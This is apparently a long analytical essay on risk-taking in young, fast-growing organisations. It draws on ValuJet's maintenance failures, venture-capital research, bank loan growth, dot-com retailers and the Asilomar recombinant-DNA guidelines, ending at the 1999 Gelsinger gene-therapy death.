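In October 1994, FAA inspectors found 35 violations at ValuJet. It had flown one aircraft with broken cargo door locks and another on more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line. The fine for these two violations, the most serious of the 35, was $8,500. In September 1995, inspectors found 58 more. ValuJet had no programme for continually checking its own maintenance, its maintenance manual conflicted with federal regulations, and it used unapproved repair procedures. ValuJet was missing the routines Stinchcombe described, although other airlines had worked them out long before.

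A special FAA review reported 130 findings on 6 May 1996. Five days later a ValuJet aircraft crashed, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board later traced the crash to a fire started by oxygen generators in the cargo hold. It blamed the maintenance contractor for preparing and packing the generators improperly, ValuJet for failing to supervise the contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

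Before the crash, ValuJet and the FAA had nineteen months of inspection reports describing an airline that was losing control of its maintenance. Yet up to the end of 1994, the FAA inspected ValuJet only about a third as often as other new large airlines, although ValuJet's incident rate was 40% above their average. The clearest failure was in acting on the information, and a longer safety record would not have fixed that.

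### Hiring experience

A company can make up for some of its inexperience by hiring people who learned elsewhere, and the evidence on founders suggests that this is worth doing. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined US government data on firms, workers and owners to find out who starts successful companies. The founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of new ventures were 45 on average when they started, compared with about 42 for founders in general. The pattern was similar in high-technology industries and in regions known for start-ups.

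Age itself probably isn't the main reason older founders do better. Azoulay and colleagues found that earlier work in the same industry predicted much greater success. Yang and Aldrich's data support this, since industry experience was the only starting condition more than weakly correlated with whether a venture closed. Older founders may also have more savings and contacts, which could account for some of their advantage.

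Azoulay and colleagues counted a company's growth or profitable sale as success, so their results don't show whether experienced founders run safer firms. Experienced founders would probably recognise familiar hazards sooner. An airline founder who has run a maintenance department, for example, should know what happens when the fleet outgrows it. In a new industry, however, the most relevant experience may come from an older industry with similar dangers, and it can mislead founders if the new dangers work differently. Extensive experience also misled the typhoid doctor described by Hogarth and colleagues.

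### Does early structure help?

Many founders put off formal job descriptions, reporting lines and written procedures because they fear these will slow the company down. A well-known theory from Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker's *The Management of Innovation* (1961) supports them. Burns and Stalker studied British firms, many of which were trying to move into electronics. They distinguished "mechanistic" organisations, with precise duties and instructions that come down a hierarchy, from "organic" ones, in which people keep redefining their tasks and consult whoever knows most. They argued that organic firms cope better with change, because a firm can't assign responsibility in advance for problems it hasn't foreseen.

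Sine, Mitsuhashi and Kirsch (2006), in *Revisiting Burns and Stalker*, tested whether this holds for new companies. They studied internet ventures from 1996 to 2001, through both the boom and the crash. They looked at how formal and specialised the founding team's roles were, and how much of the organisation worked in administration. The more structured ventures performed better, although Burns and Stalker's theory implies that those with less structure should have done better in such a turbulent market.

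Both findings could be right. An old firm has usually accumulated more rules than it needs, so loosening them lets people respond to change. A new firm starts with almost no rules, so its staff may spend their time working out who is responsible for what, and some structure frees them to deal with the market.

Growth makes this more pressing because the number of possible pairs of colleagues rises faster than headcount. A company of 50 people has 1,225 pairs, and a company of 100 has 4,950. Nobody can sort out responsibilities by talking to everyone, but a newcomer who knows who handles faults only has to find that person.

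Yang and Aldrich also found that what founders did after starting mattered more than what they started with. Ventures survived longer if their founders raised more money, established routines and made the business visible to outsiders, even after allowing for revenue and profit. But they measured routines by whether founders had begun a business plan, signed an ownership agreement, or retained an accountant or lawyer. Founders who expect to succeed may be more willing to take these steps, so the routines may partly reflect a promising business rather than cause its survival. The same objection applies to Sine and colleagues' result, because good ventures may attract specialists more easily.

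A Stanford study by James Baron and Michael Hannan, described in *Organizational Blueprints for Success in High-Tech Start-Ups* (2002), complicates the case for formal structure. From the mid-1990s, their team followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley and asked founders what kind of organisation they had intended to build. Some founders planned to rely on formal procedures, which the researchers called the bureaucracy model. Others followed a commitment model, hiring people who fitted the company's values and counting on loyalty and peer pressure to keep work on track. The remaining models relied on exceptional recruits, a shared engineering culture, or close supervision by the founder.

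The commitment companies were the least likely to fail and among the quickest to go public. They also had relatively few administrators, which suggests that more administration isn't always better. They still had structure, because employees shared a clear idea of how to behave. Companies that changed from one model to another lost more staff and were more likely to fail, so a consistent way of working may matter more than a formal one.

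None of these studies of structure measured accidents, injuries or losses to outsiders. Structure could improve risk decisions or make them worse. In a close-knit company, an employee who trusts her colleagues may report a danger early, or she may keep quiet to avoid letting them down. Formal roles make it clear who must receive a warning, but they can also lead people to treat a danger as somebody else's job.

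Airlines are a useful test because the law requires them to have structure from the start. Before its first flight, a new US airline had to satisfy the Department of Transportation about its managers and finances, and the FAA about its manuals, aircraft, facilities and staff. New airlines still had more incidents than established ones. The requirements may still have helped, since nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them. But having a manual wasn't enough at ValuJet, where the manual conflicted with the regulations.

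There is still a good argument for settling some things early. Ruef notes that organisations often get locked into the structures of their first years, and changing theirs hurt the Stanford companies. A company that waits until it has 1,000 employees to decide who must be told about a hazard, and who may delay a launch because of it, will probably find the change harder than it would have been with 20. The founders should expect to revise detailed technical rules often, though, because they write them when they know least about the product.

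Structure that works for a small company can also become inadequate as it grows. ValuJet passed its initial checks when it was about to fly two aircraft, but the same arrangements were inadequate for 47. After the crash it agreed to suspend its flights. The terms of its return in September 1996 covered its size as well as its procedures. It could start with no more than nine aircraft and add up to six more.

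## How does a flood of investment change the risks companies take?

Growth as fast as ValuJet's takes a lot of money, and investors supply it readily in a hot market. The best evidence suggests that they then fund riskier companies, which fail more often but are worth more when they succeed, though a common complaint is that they become careless and fund bad ones.

### Start-ups funded in hot markets

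Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young companies in return for shares. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) studied 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. By the end of 2010, 27% of them had gone bankrupt and 11% had gone public, meaning they had sold shares on a stock exchange.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted how many start-ups received their first funding in each quarter and compared the busier half of the quarters with the quieter half. The last three rows of the table cover only the companies that went public.

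| | Busier quarters | Quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Average first investment | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Went bankrupt | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed within three years of first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Companies funded in hot markets succeeded less often, but the successes were larger, and other inventors cited their patents more often. This wider spread of outcomes suggests that investors had not simply chosen worse companies, because that should have made successes smaller as well as rarer.

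The table exaggerates the difference in value, partly because companies funded at different times went public under different stock market conditions. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared companies that went public in the same year, and adjusted for their industry, age, revenue and money raised. Companies funded in a fairly busy quarter (busier than 75% of quarters) had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for those funded in a fairly quiet one (busier than 25%). Companies from the busier quarter that went public were worth $54 million more.

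Start-ups from quieter quarters had an expected value of roughly $26 million (a 13% chance of being worth $200 million), compared with about $25 million for those from busier quarters (a 10% chance of being worth $254 million). This leaves out companies that other firms bought, but it suggests that hot markets made start-ups riskier without changing their average value much.

The dot-com boom accounts for much of the extra failure. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf left out start-ups funded from 1998 to 2000, the link between busy quarters and bankruptcy shrank by more than half but didn't disappear. The link between busy quarters and higher values stayed about the same.

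Those years also produced one of the best investments in venture capital history. In early 1999 the venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google, which was entering a market that Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated. Sequoia's stake was worth $4 billion when it sold in 2005. A partner at another firm, Bessemer, had declined to meet Google's founders, who were renting his friend's garage.

### Did the money cause the extra risk?

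Hot markets and risky start-ups could go together even if money had no effect on risk. An invention such as the web browser makes many uncertain new businesses possible, and investors rush to fund them. To isolate the effect of money, researchers need a change in its supply that is unrelated to the start-ups' prospects.

Venture capital funding can rise even when nobody has just invented anything, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found one reason in how pension funds and university endowments invest. These institutions tend to set aside an amount for "private equity", which includes both venture capital and buyout funds. Buyout funds use borrowed money to buy established companies, often in old industries such as manufacturing. When the institutions put more into private equity as a whole, venture capital funds receive some of the extra.

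The calculation first uses the amount that buyout funds raised five to eight quarters earlier to predict how many start-ups would receive venture capital in a given quarter. It then uses only this predicted number to explain what happened to the start-ups. This method, which economists call an instrumental variables estimate, leaves out any rise in investment that came purely from exciting new technology.

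The effects were at least as large with the two-step method. If new technology fully explained them, they should have shrunk. In the simple comparison, when 10% more start-ups were funded in a quarter, their chance of bankruptcy was about 1.4 percentage points higher, and those that went public were worth about 2% more. With the two-step method, the differences were about 1.5 points and 4.6%.

The method assumes that buyout fundraising is unrelated to how risky start-up investments will be two years later. That assumption could fail if general optimism among investors both filled buyout funds and made venture capitalists bolder for years afterwards. The two-year delay makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

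Investors have a sensible reason to take more risk when money is plentiful. A start-up usually needs several rounds of funding, and a promising one can fail in a cold market because nobody funds the next round. In a hot market, an investor can pay for a first experiment and expect others to fund the second if it goes well. The data fit this explanation, since investors in busy quarters backed younger companies and shared each investment among fewer partners, as if they worried less about having to provide the next round themselves.

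The same investors changed what they funded as the market heated up, so the arrival of newcomers can't account for the whole pattern. Failures rose about as much for experienced investors as for inexperienced ones, but only the experienced investors clearly had bigger successes to make up for them. An inexperienced investor who takes the same risks as an experienced one may therefore have more failures without bigger successes.

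All these outcomes are financial or technical. A start-up developing a drug that probably won't work is a very risky investment, but if the drug fails in a test tube, nobody outside the company is hurt. The study also covers which companies receive money, not how their managers behave once they have it. Most of these companies were tiny compared with the AI labs that now raise billions.

### Do investors restrain founders or push them?

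Since the 1990s, most economists and lawyers who study venture capital have seen investors as monitors. An investor knows less about the company than its founder, who might be lazy or spend the money on luxuries. Investors therefore pay founders mainly in shares, provide only one or two years' money at a time, and sit on the board to see how founders use it. Some of these scholars worried that founders with so much to gain from success would take too much risk, but they expected investors to prevent it.

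Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that investors want more risk than founders do, and that founders often need persuading to take it.

Their argument starts from how venture funds make money. In one large institution's records, about 6% of venture investments produced about 60% of the returns. If a fund puts equal amounts into 20 companies, loses everything on 19 and gets back 60 times its money on the last, it has tripled its money. The fund's managers typically keep 20% of the profits and bear none of the losses. The pension funds that invest in the fund have most of their money elsewhere, so one bankruptcy hardly matters to them. The founder, by contrast, may have nearly all her wealth in a single company.

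Broughman and Wansley give an example of a start-up that needs $20 million from investors. Its sale price depends on its strategy and on which of four equally likely scenarios occurs. The right-hand columns of the table below show what remains after the investors have taken back their $20 million.

| Turn of events | Cautious: sale price | Bold: sale price | Cautious: remainder | Bold: remainder |
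|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $25 million | $50 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| 4 | $75 million | $150 million | $55 million | $130 million |
| Average | $33 million | $50 million | $15 million | $40 million |

If everyone held ordinary shares, the founder would prefer the cautious strategy, because she would get something whatever happened. But venture capitalists usually buy preferred stock, which entitles them to their money back before the founder gets anything. A modest success is then worth no more to her than a complete failure, so the bold strategy is at least as good for her in all four cases.

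Preferred stock gives the founder a reason to gamble, but it also makes the deal less attractive to her. In the example, she ends up with nothing half the time. Her average payout is $30 million, yet Broughman and Wansley estimate that a founder who dislikes risk would value it at no more than about $13 million in guaranteed cash.

Investors can make up for this by reducing what she stands to lose. If they buy $2 million of her shares early, when the company is doing well, her average payout stays at $30 million but its value to her rises to about $15 million. They can also promise not to replace her if the company struggles, and to help her find a buyer or a new job if it fails. These promises are mostly unwritten, so they depend on the investors' reputation among founders.

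In return, the founder pursues the kind of growth that might produce a huge success. Broughman and Wansley describe start-ups that hire people without vetting them, release unfinished products and neglect legal compliance to grow faster. Some sell below cost to drive out rivals. Others sell an illegal product and hope it becomes popular enough that the law changes.

The founder and the investors both get something in return for the risks they take. Other shareholders, such as employees, have no part in that deal, and neither does the public, so nobody compensates them if it goes wrong.

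Some evidence fits this account. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of start-up boards that venture capitalists controlled after the first large funding round fell from 37% to 10%. The venture capitalists who backed FTX didn't take board seats at all. But competition could also explain why investors supervise less, because a fund that insists on control may lose a popular founder to a rival. Cloud computing has also made software companies cheaper to start, which encourages funds to make many small investments and watch each one less closely. Broughman and Wansley accept that these explanations may all be partly right. In their own example, they chose the numbers and assumed that the bold strategy is more valuable.

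The older view and the newer one can both be right. An investor loses money when a founder steals or stops working, and so has good reason to watch for both. But the same investor may gain from a risk whose worst consequences fall on outsiders. Close supervision by investors could therefore make a company more honest and harder-working without making it safer for the public.

### A good bet for the company and a bad one for society

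An invented example shows how large the conflict can be. A company can choose a safe plan that earns 20 or a risky plan with a 10% chance of earning 400, which is 40 on average. The risky plan also has a 5% chance of causing 600 in damage to outsiders, which is 30 on average. A third option is to take the risky plan and spend 4 on a safeguard that cuts the chance of damage to 1%.

| Plan | Average gain to the company | Average loss to outsiders | Average gain to everyone together |
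|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Risky | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Risky, with the safeguard | 36 | 6 | 30 |

If outsiders can't make the company pay for the damage, it will choose the risky plan without the safeguard, which is the worst of the three plans for society. The best plan for society is also risky, so a rule that simply discouraged risky plans would discourage that one too.

Investors who own many such companies can spread their own risk, but this doesn't reduce the risk to the public. Suppose a fund owns 20 companies that face the same choice, and their outcomes are independent. If they all choose the risky plan without the safeguard, there is an 88% chance that at least one will earn 400, which is as much as all 20 would earn from the safe plan, so the gamble is fairly comfortable for the fund. But there is a 64% chance that at least one company will cause 600 in damage, and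 the expected total damage from all 20 is 600.

Plentiful capital could help if the law makes companies pay for the harm they cause. A company can't pay out more than it has, and its shareholders normally don't have to cover the rest. If a company has 50, a four-percentage-point cut in the chance of losing it is worth 2 on average, so the company has no financial reason to spend 4 on the safeguard. For a company with 200, the same safeguard is worth 8, so it will buy the safeguard and choose the plan that is best for everyone.

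This works only if the victims can prove who harmed them, which was very difficult with a hazard like CFCs. The company must also still have the money when the claims arrive. If it has spent the money on growth, it is no easier to hold responsible than a poor company. Still, money can pay for safety directly, and having too little is also dangerous. A shortage of money was one possible explanation for the poor records of some new airlines.

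### Fast growth at banks

The founders and investors in these examples know the odds, but they may not during a boom. Banks are a good test case because a bank can grow quickly just by lending to people it would otherwise turn down, and the bad loans take a few years to appear.

Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why does fast loan growth predict poor performance for banks?*, studied 664 banks listed on American stock exchanges between 1972 and 2013. Each year they ranked the banks by loan growth over the previous three years, then followed their share prices for up to three more years.

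Shares in the fastest-growing 25% of banks returned about 7 percentage points less per year than shares in the slowest-growing 25%. Over three years, the gap was more than 22 points. The annual gap narrowed to 4 to 5 points when Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared each bank with others of similar size, valuation and recent share performance.

Investors seem not to have realised that the new loans were riskier. If they had, they would have paid less for the shares from the start, and there would have been no reason for the shares to do worse later. Professional analysts made the same mistake. They expected the fast-growing banks to keep growing much faster than the others and overestimated their profits.

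The banks' own accounts suggest that managers were mistaken too. A bank sets money aside each year for loans it expects to go bad. While they were growing, the fast-growing banks set aside less than the slow-growing ones and were more profitable. Three years later, they were setting aside more than the slow-growing banks and their return on assets was lower, by about a fifth of the average bank's return.

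Fahlenbrach and colleagues considered several other explanations. Recessions can't account for the result, because the researchers compared banks within the same year. Acquisitions don't explain it, because profits fell mainly after banks had expanded their own lending. The fast growers also weren't simply a permanent group of badly run banks. Of the 596 banks in one comparison, 256 had been in both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing quarter of banks at different times, and a given bank's shares did worse after its fast years than after its slow ones.

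The possibility that managers knew about the danger and hid it is harder to rule out. Executives whose pay depends on this year's profit might make risky loans and deliberately set aside too little for losses. Fahlenbrach and colleagues find this less convincing, because the pattern lasted for more than 40 years while pay schemes changed greatly, and auditors, boards and regulators would all have had to keep missing it. Their argument is reasonable, but the bank's accounts would look very similar whether its managers misjudged the risk or hid it. The evidence that investors and analysts misjudged the risk is therefore stronger than the evidence that managers did.

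At the end of their fast growth, these banks looked better run than the others. That is a reason for caution about Eisenhardt's fast deciders, whose results she followed for only about a year. Lending is an old business, with long records of past losses and regulators who check the books. If rapid growth can hide risk there, it could probably do so more easily in a newer industry without such records, although the bank study didn't test that. The study looked at growth in lending, not a flood of investors' money, and it measured losses to shareholders.

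### Getting big fast

Internet retailers grew rapidly in the late 1990s and attracted a flood of investment. In the first three months of 2000, Internet start-ups raised $17 billion, more than three quarters of all venture capital raised, according to Giese and Oliva in *Limits to growth on the new economy*. Many spent the money on low prices and heavy advertising to get big fast.

The strategy makes sense if being the biggest brings a lasting advantage. A telephone network, for example, becomes more useful to each customer as others join. Giese and Oliva point out that online shops had little of this effect. A customer gains nothing directly from using the most popular shop and can easily switch to another. A large shop may have lower costs and more customer reviews, but these are smaller advantages.

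Online pet shops, for example, spent far more than they took in. At least a dozen teams sent business plans for such shops to venture capitalists in late 1998 and early 1999. In 1999 Pets.com lost $61.8 million on sales of $5.8 million, or more than $10 for each dollar of sales. Its rival Petopia lost nearly $12 for each dollar of sales. Amazon, which was following a similar strategy in books, lost about 44 cents. Pets.com sold shares to the public at $11 in February 2000, and by early May they were worth less than $3.

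Other markets were just as crowded. *Shakeouts in the new economy* (2012) counts at least 150 online brokers and 1,000 travel sites. It also counts about 1,500 online exchanges for trade between businesses at their peak, up from 280 a year earlier. If a market has room for one dominant company and investors fund 30, at least 29 will fail to dominate it, however well they are run. Each investment might still be reasonable if the winner's returns are large enough, the kind of gamble Broughman and Wansley describe.

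Oliva, Sterman and Giese (2003) argue in *Limits to Growth in the New Economy* that many online retailers also grew too fast to deliver orders or look after their customers. Supporters of getting big fast had concentrated on the feedback loops that speed growth up, in which more customers bring in more money, which brings in more customers. They had paid too little attention to the loops that slow growth down, such as when a company grows faster than it can train staff, so its service gets worse and customers leave.

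Oliva and colleagues built a computer simulation of competing retailers to study how these loops interact. It calculates demand, market share, service quality, staff skill and turnover, and the company's stock market value, each of which can affect the others. They fitted it to the online book market, with Amazon as the test case, and tested growth strategies under different assumptions about customers, competitors and investors. An earlier version by Giese and Oliva left out expansion into new kinds of product, an important part of Amazon's strategy, so it couldn't be used to judge whether Amazon would eventually be worth its price.

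A simpler example shows why faster growth harms service more. Suppose a shop has 100 trained employees who each handle 10 orders a day, and a new employee handles only 5 during the first three months. If orders and staff both grow by 20% in those three months, the shop can handle 1,100 of its 1,200 daily orders, so about 8% are late. If both double, it can handle 1,500 of 2,000, so 25% are late.

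Investment can shorten or lengthen a shop's delays, depending on how the shop spends it. Advertising can bring in customers within days, while training staff takes months, so a shop that spends its new capital on advertising falls further behind. If it first hired 100 extra people and trained them for three months, it could double its orders without any delays. But it would have to pay them before there was work for them, which is hard to justify to investors who judge the company by its growth.

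Late parcels at least produce complaints, whereas ValuJet's passengers couldn't see that its maintenance was falling behind.

Pets.com was not typical of dot-coms. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller found a five-year survival rate of nearly half, which is good evidence against the view that the Internet boom consisted mostly of worthless businesses. It is weaker evidence about the strategy of getting big fast, because a small online shop that never raised much money or tried to dominate its market also counts as a survivor. To judge the strategy, researchers would have to compare similar companies that did and didn't follow it, looking at what they cost their investors as well as whether they stayed open.

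## How did early biotechnology handle hazards it did not yet understand?

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists had a powerful new technique, recombinant DNA, and worries about its dangers several years before investors put much money into it, whereas internet retailers had plenty of money before anyone knew whether their plans worked. To use the technique, a researcher cuts open a plasmid (a small loop of DNA found in bacteria), joins a piece of another species' DNA to it and puts the loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign DNA whenever it divides.

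### From a pause to a set of rules

Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* traces concern about recombinant DNA to Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford. In 1971 she told a summer course about a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. An alarmed instructor phoned Berg, and Berg and Mertz dropped the experiment. Their restraint did not stop others from doing similar work. Two years later, another of Berg's students worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer on a gene-cloning experiment of a kind that Mertz could not do because of these concerns.

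In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, asked researchers worldwide to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They worried that a dangerous gene might spread, because the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria. They admitted that this was a "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting.

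Many scientists protested the pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause was fairly easy to keep because it covered only some experiments and Berg's group had already proposed a meeting to review it.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists from 15 countries. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if researchers took precautions, which should be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved. They wanted to keep a few experiments on hold, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs.

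NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met within a day of the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules. Writing permanent rules took another 16 months, partly because NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing that many scientists resented. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements were losing their hold on scientists, and that critics in several towns were threatening to get the research banned or regulated locally. The guidelines he issued in June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH noted in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

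### Matching the precautions to the danger

The scientists at Asilomar couldn't measure the risk of an experiment, but they thought they could rank experiments roughly and demand more protection for the worrying ones. The table gives examples from *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Each grade adds to the laboratory precautions of the one above it.

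| Risk | Example | Laboratory | Bacteria and plasmids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | Putting frog DNA into bacteria | Staff only, no pipetting by mouth, cabinets for work that makes spray | Safest available |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of rat DNA into bacteria | Gloves, inward air flow, more use of cabinets | Types that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
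| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to another antibiotic | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste | Rigorously tested types that can grow only in the laboratory |

Rat DNA ranked as riskier than frog DNA because a warm-blooded animal's DNA seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A researcher copying random pieces of rat DNA would not know what each piece did, but once she had isolated one and shown it was harmless, she could move it to a low-risk laboratory.

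NIH's guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. In Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, an NIH official describes P1 as an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. In P4 laboratories, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. EK1 used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2 and EK3, researchers altered the strain so that it would probably die if it escaped, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight. They sent NIH evidence of how well the altered strain survived.

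Using both kinds of barrier can greatly reduce the risk. If one experiment in 1,000 lets bacteria escape, and bacteria survive in one escape in 10,000, then both barriers will fail in only one experiment in 10 million, provided the failures are independent. But a careless laboratory might both spill its bacteria and use the wrong strain, so the real benefit could be smaller.

### The race for the insulin gene

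By early 1977, groups at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Harvard and the City of Hope hospital were racing to clone the insulin gene. Bacteria carrying the gene might one day make insulin for people with diabetes. Researchers worked day and night near the end of such a race, but NIH's committee met once a quarter.

Boyer's laboratory at UCSF had built a plasmid called pBR322, which was easier to use than earlier ones and, its designers thought, safer. The committee provisionally approved it in January 1977, but nobody could use it until NIH's director had certified it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich apparently thought the provisional approval was enough and began cloning the rat insulin gene. Peter Seeburg, also at UCSF, used the same plasmid to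 clone the rat growth hormone gene.

Cook-Deegan reports that Ullrich knew by 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid. He still confirmed on 2 March that he had the gene, and destroyed the bacteria only on 19 March, after his department head had spoken to NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with an older plasmid, which NIH certified in April. UCSF announced its success on 23 May without mentioning the breach.

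The public found out on 30 September from a reporter at the journal *Science*. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), other scientists were by then asking how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. The Senate held hearings, but investigations by UCSF and NIH ended without further action.

The breach put nobody in danger. Tests finished in May showed that pBR322 was safer than the plasmid Ullrich used to replace it, and NIH certified it in July. But he didn't have those results in February. His first use of the plasmid was an honest mistake, but he kept using it for weeks after learning that it wasn't yet certified, which is much harder to defend.

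The affair also led to a long patent dispute. In 1995 a federal judge questioned the findings of the earlier investigations and ruled that misconduct had made two of the university's insulin patents unenforceable. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), but agreed that the disputed claims in one of the patents were invalid because that patent didn't adequately describe the DNA it claimed.

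NIH's procedures had made a mistake likely, because its office was badly understaffed and laboratories often learned of decisions by phone. Congress was also considering much tighter rules in the spring of 1977, which was a strong reason to keep a breach quiet. Cook-Deegan thinks news of a breach then might have led to legislation.

The guidelines were also hard to change. Fredrickson writes that within six months they clearly needed revision, but NIH hadn't included a procedure for revising them, so they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. The version that took effect in January 1979 relaxed many requirements and let anyone propose a change. After that, NIH revised the rules about every three months.

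### What companies did

The 1976 guidelines applied only to research that NIH funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they funded. Agencies could enforce the guidelines against researchers who received federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but private companies were free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

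Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech in 1976. Some of the company's early work took place in Boyer's UCSF laboratory, where the guidelines applied because the university received NIH money. Genentech had no legal duty to follow them in its own laboratory. In 1978 Genentech and scientists at City of Hope became the first to make human insulin in bacteria, and Genentech licensed the process to the drug company Eli Lilly.

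Genentech's team legitimately faced fewer safety rules by building the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. Scientists at Asilomar had put purified DNA with a known, harmless function in the low-risk grade, and random human DNA at least one grade higher. A gene built from scratch can't contain a hidden virus, so the method avoided the danger too. Klee, a blogger summarising Sally Smith Hughes's history of Genentech, attributes much of the company's success to "dodging regulations", but that is thin evidence that it broke any rule.

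Companies still had reasons to comply with the guidelines. Several places, including Berkeley and Emeryville near San Francisco, made them compulsory for everyone. Ignoring them could also strengthen the case for a national law. Government officials devised an incentive too. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* explains that an inventor who certified compliance could have a patent application processed faster.

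Manufacturing raised a new problem because companies wanted to grow bacteria in large vats. The Asilomar scientists had asked everyone to defer experiments with more than ten litres of culture if the product might be harmful. Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly acknowledges in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that work on insulin began before federal guidelines existed for production on this scale. In January 1980 NIH added a procedure for companies to register experiments voluntarily, with a promise to protect their trade secrets. Talbot says that many companies used it, but this doesn't show how many stayed away or whether those that registered followed the rules every day.

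The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had much more power over companies than the National Institutes of Health (NIH) did. A firm can't legally test a new drug on people or sell it without the FDA's permission, whoever paid for the research. This gives FDA officials the authority to stop a trial against the wishes of the people running it. Recombinant insulin therefore had to pass an outside review before it reached patients, even though no law had required Genentech to follow NIH's guidelines in the laboratory.

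### Was Asilomar a success?

By 1983, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones, and nobody had demonstrated any hazard. If a million of those clones were similar and independent, and any harm would have been noticed, the absence of harm would rule out a rate of harm above about 3 in a million clones.

Many of the Asilomar restrictions proved unnecessary, and critics argue that Asilomar caused needless delay. That alone doesn't make the original pause a bad decision. In 1974 researchers had very little evidence about what the new bacteria could do, and a seven-month wait for a meeting was a minor setback compared with a possible epidemic. It is harder to defend leaving the rules unchanged for so long after a June 1977 workshop, where experts agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli, into a dangerous germ. The revised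 guidelines took effect 18 months later.

Another objection is that scientists were judging their own work. Most of the scientists invited to Asilomar were molecular biologists from universities and government, and NIH's committee originally had 14 members, all scientists. They seem to have overestimated the danger, even though they had a stake in the research. Fredrickson regrets the lack of experts on infection, who knew better how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The committee needed people who knew more about the hazard as well as people with less to gain from the research.

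The public got a say later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to the higher-risk research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. The members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under NIH's guidelines with a few extra restrictions. NIH added two non-scientists to its own committee that year and expanded it to 25 members in 1978, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health.

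The agenda at Asilomar was also narrow. The scientists discussed how to keep organisms from escaping, but not deliberate misuse or whether people should alter human genes at all. Some of the wider questions came up at NIH's public hearing in 1976. According to the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that nobody could recall an organism once it had escaped, and the philosopher Daniel Callahan asked whether scientists should have to prove that their work was safe. Defenders of the narrow agenda usually argue that the scientists could agree on laboratory precautions in four days, but not on the ethics of genetic engineering.

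About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The programme was much broader than the original, covering biological weapons, artificial intelligence and organisms intended for use outside the laboratory, and the organisers invited many people from outside biology. This answers the complaint about the original agenda, but participants with so many subjects to discuss will find it harder to agree on rules as specific as those of 1975.

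### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells. By the 1990s, the FDA, NIH's advisory committee and review boards at the researchers' own hospitals all reviewed proposed trials. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a University of Pennsylvania trial that all of these bodies had approved.

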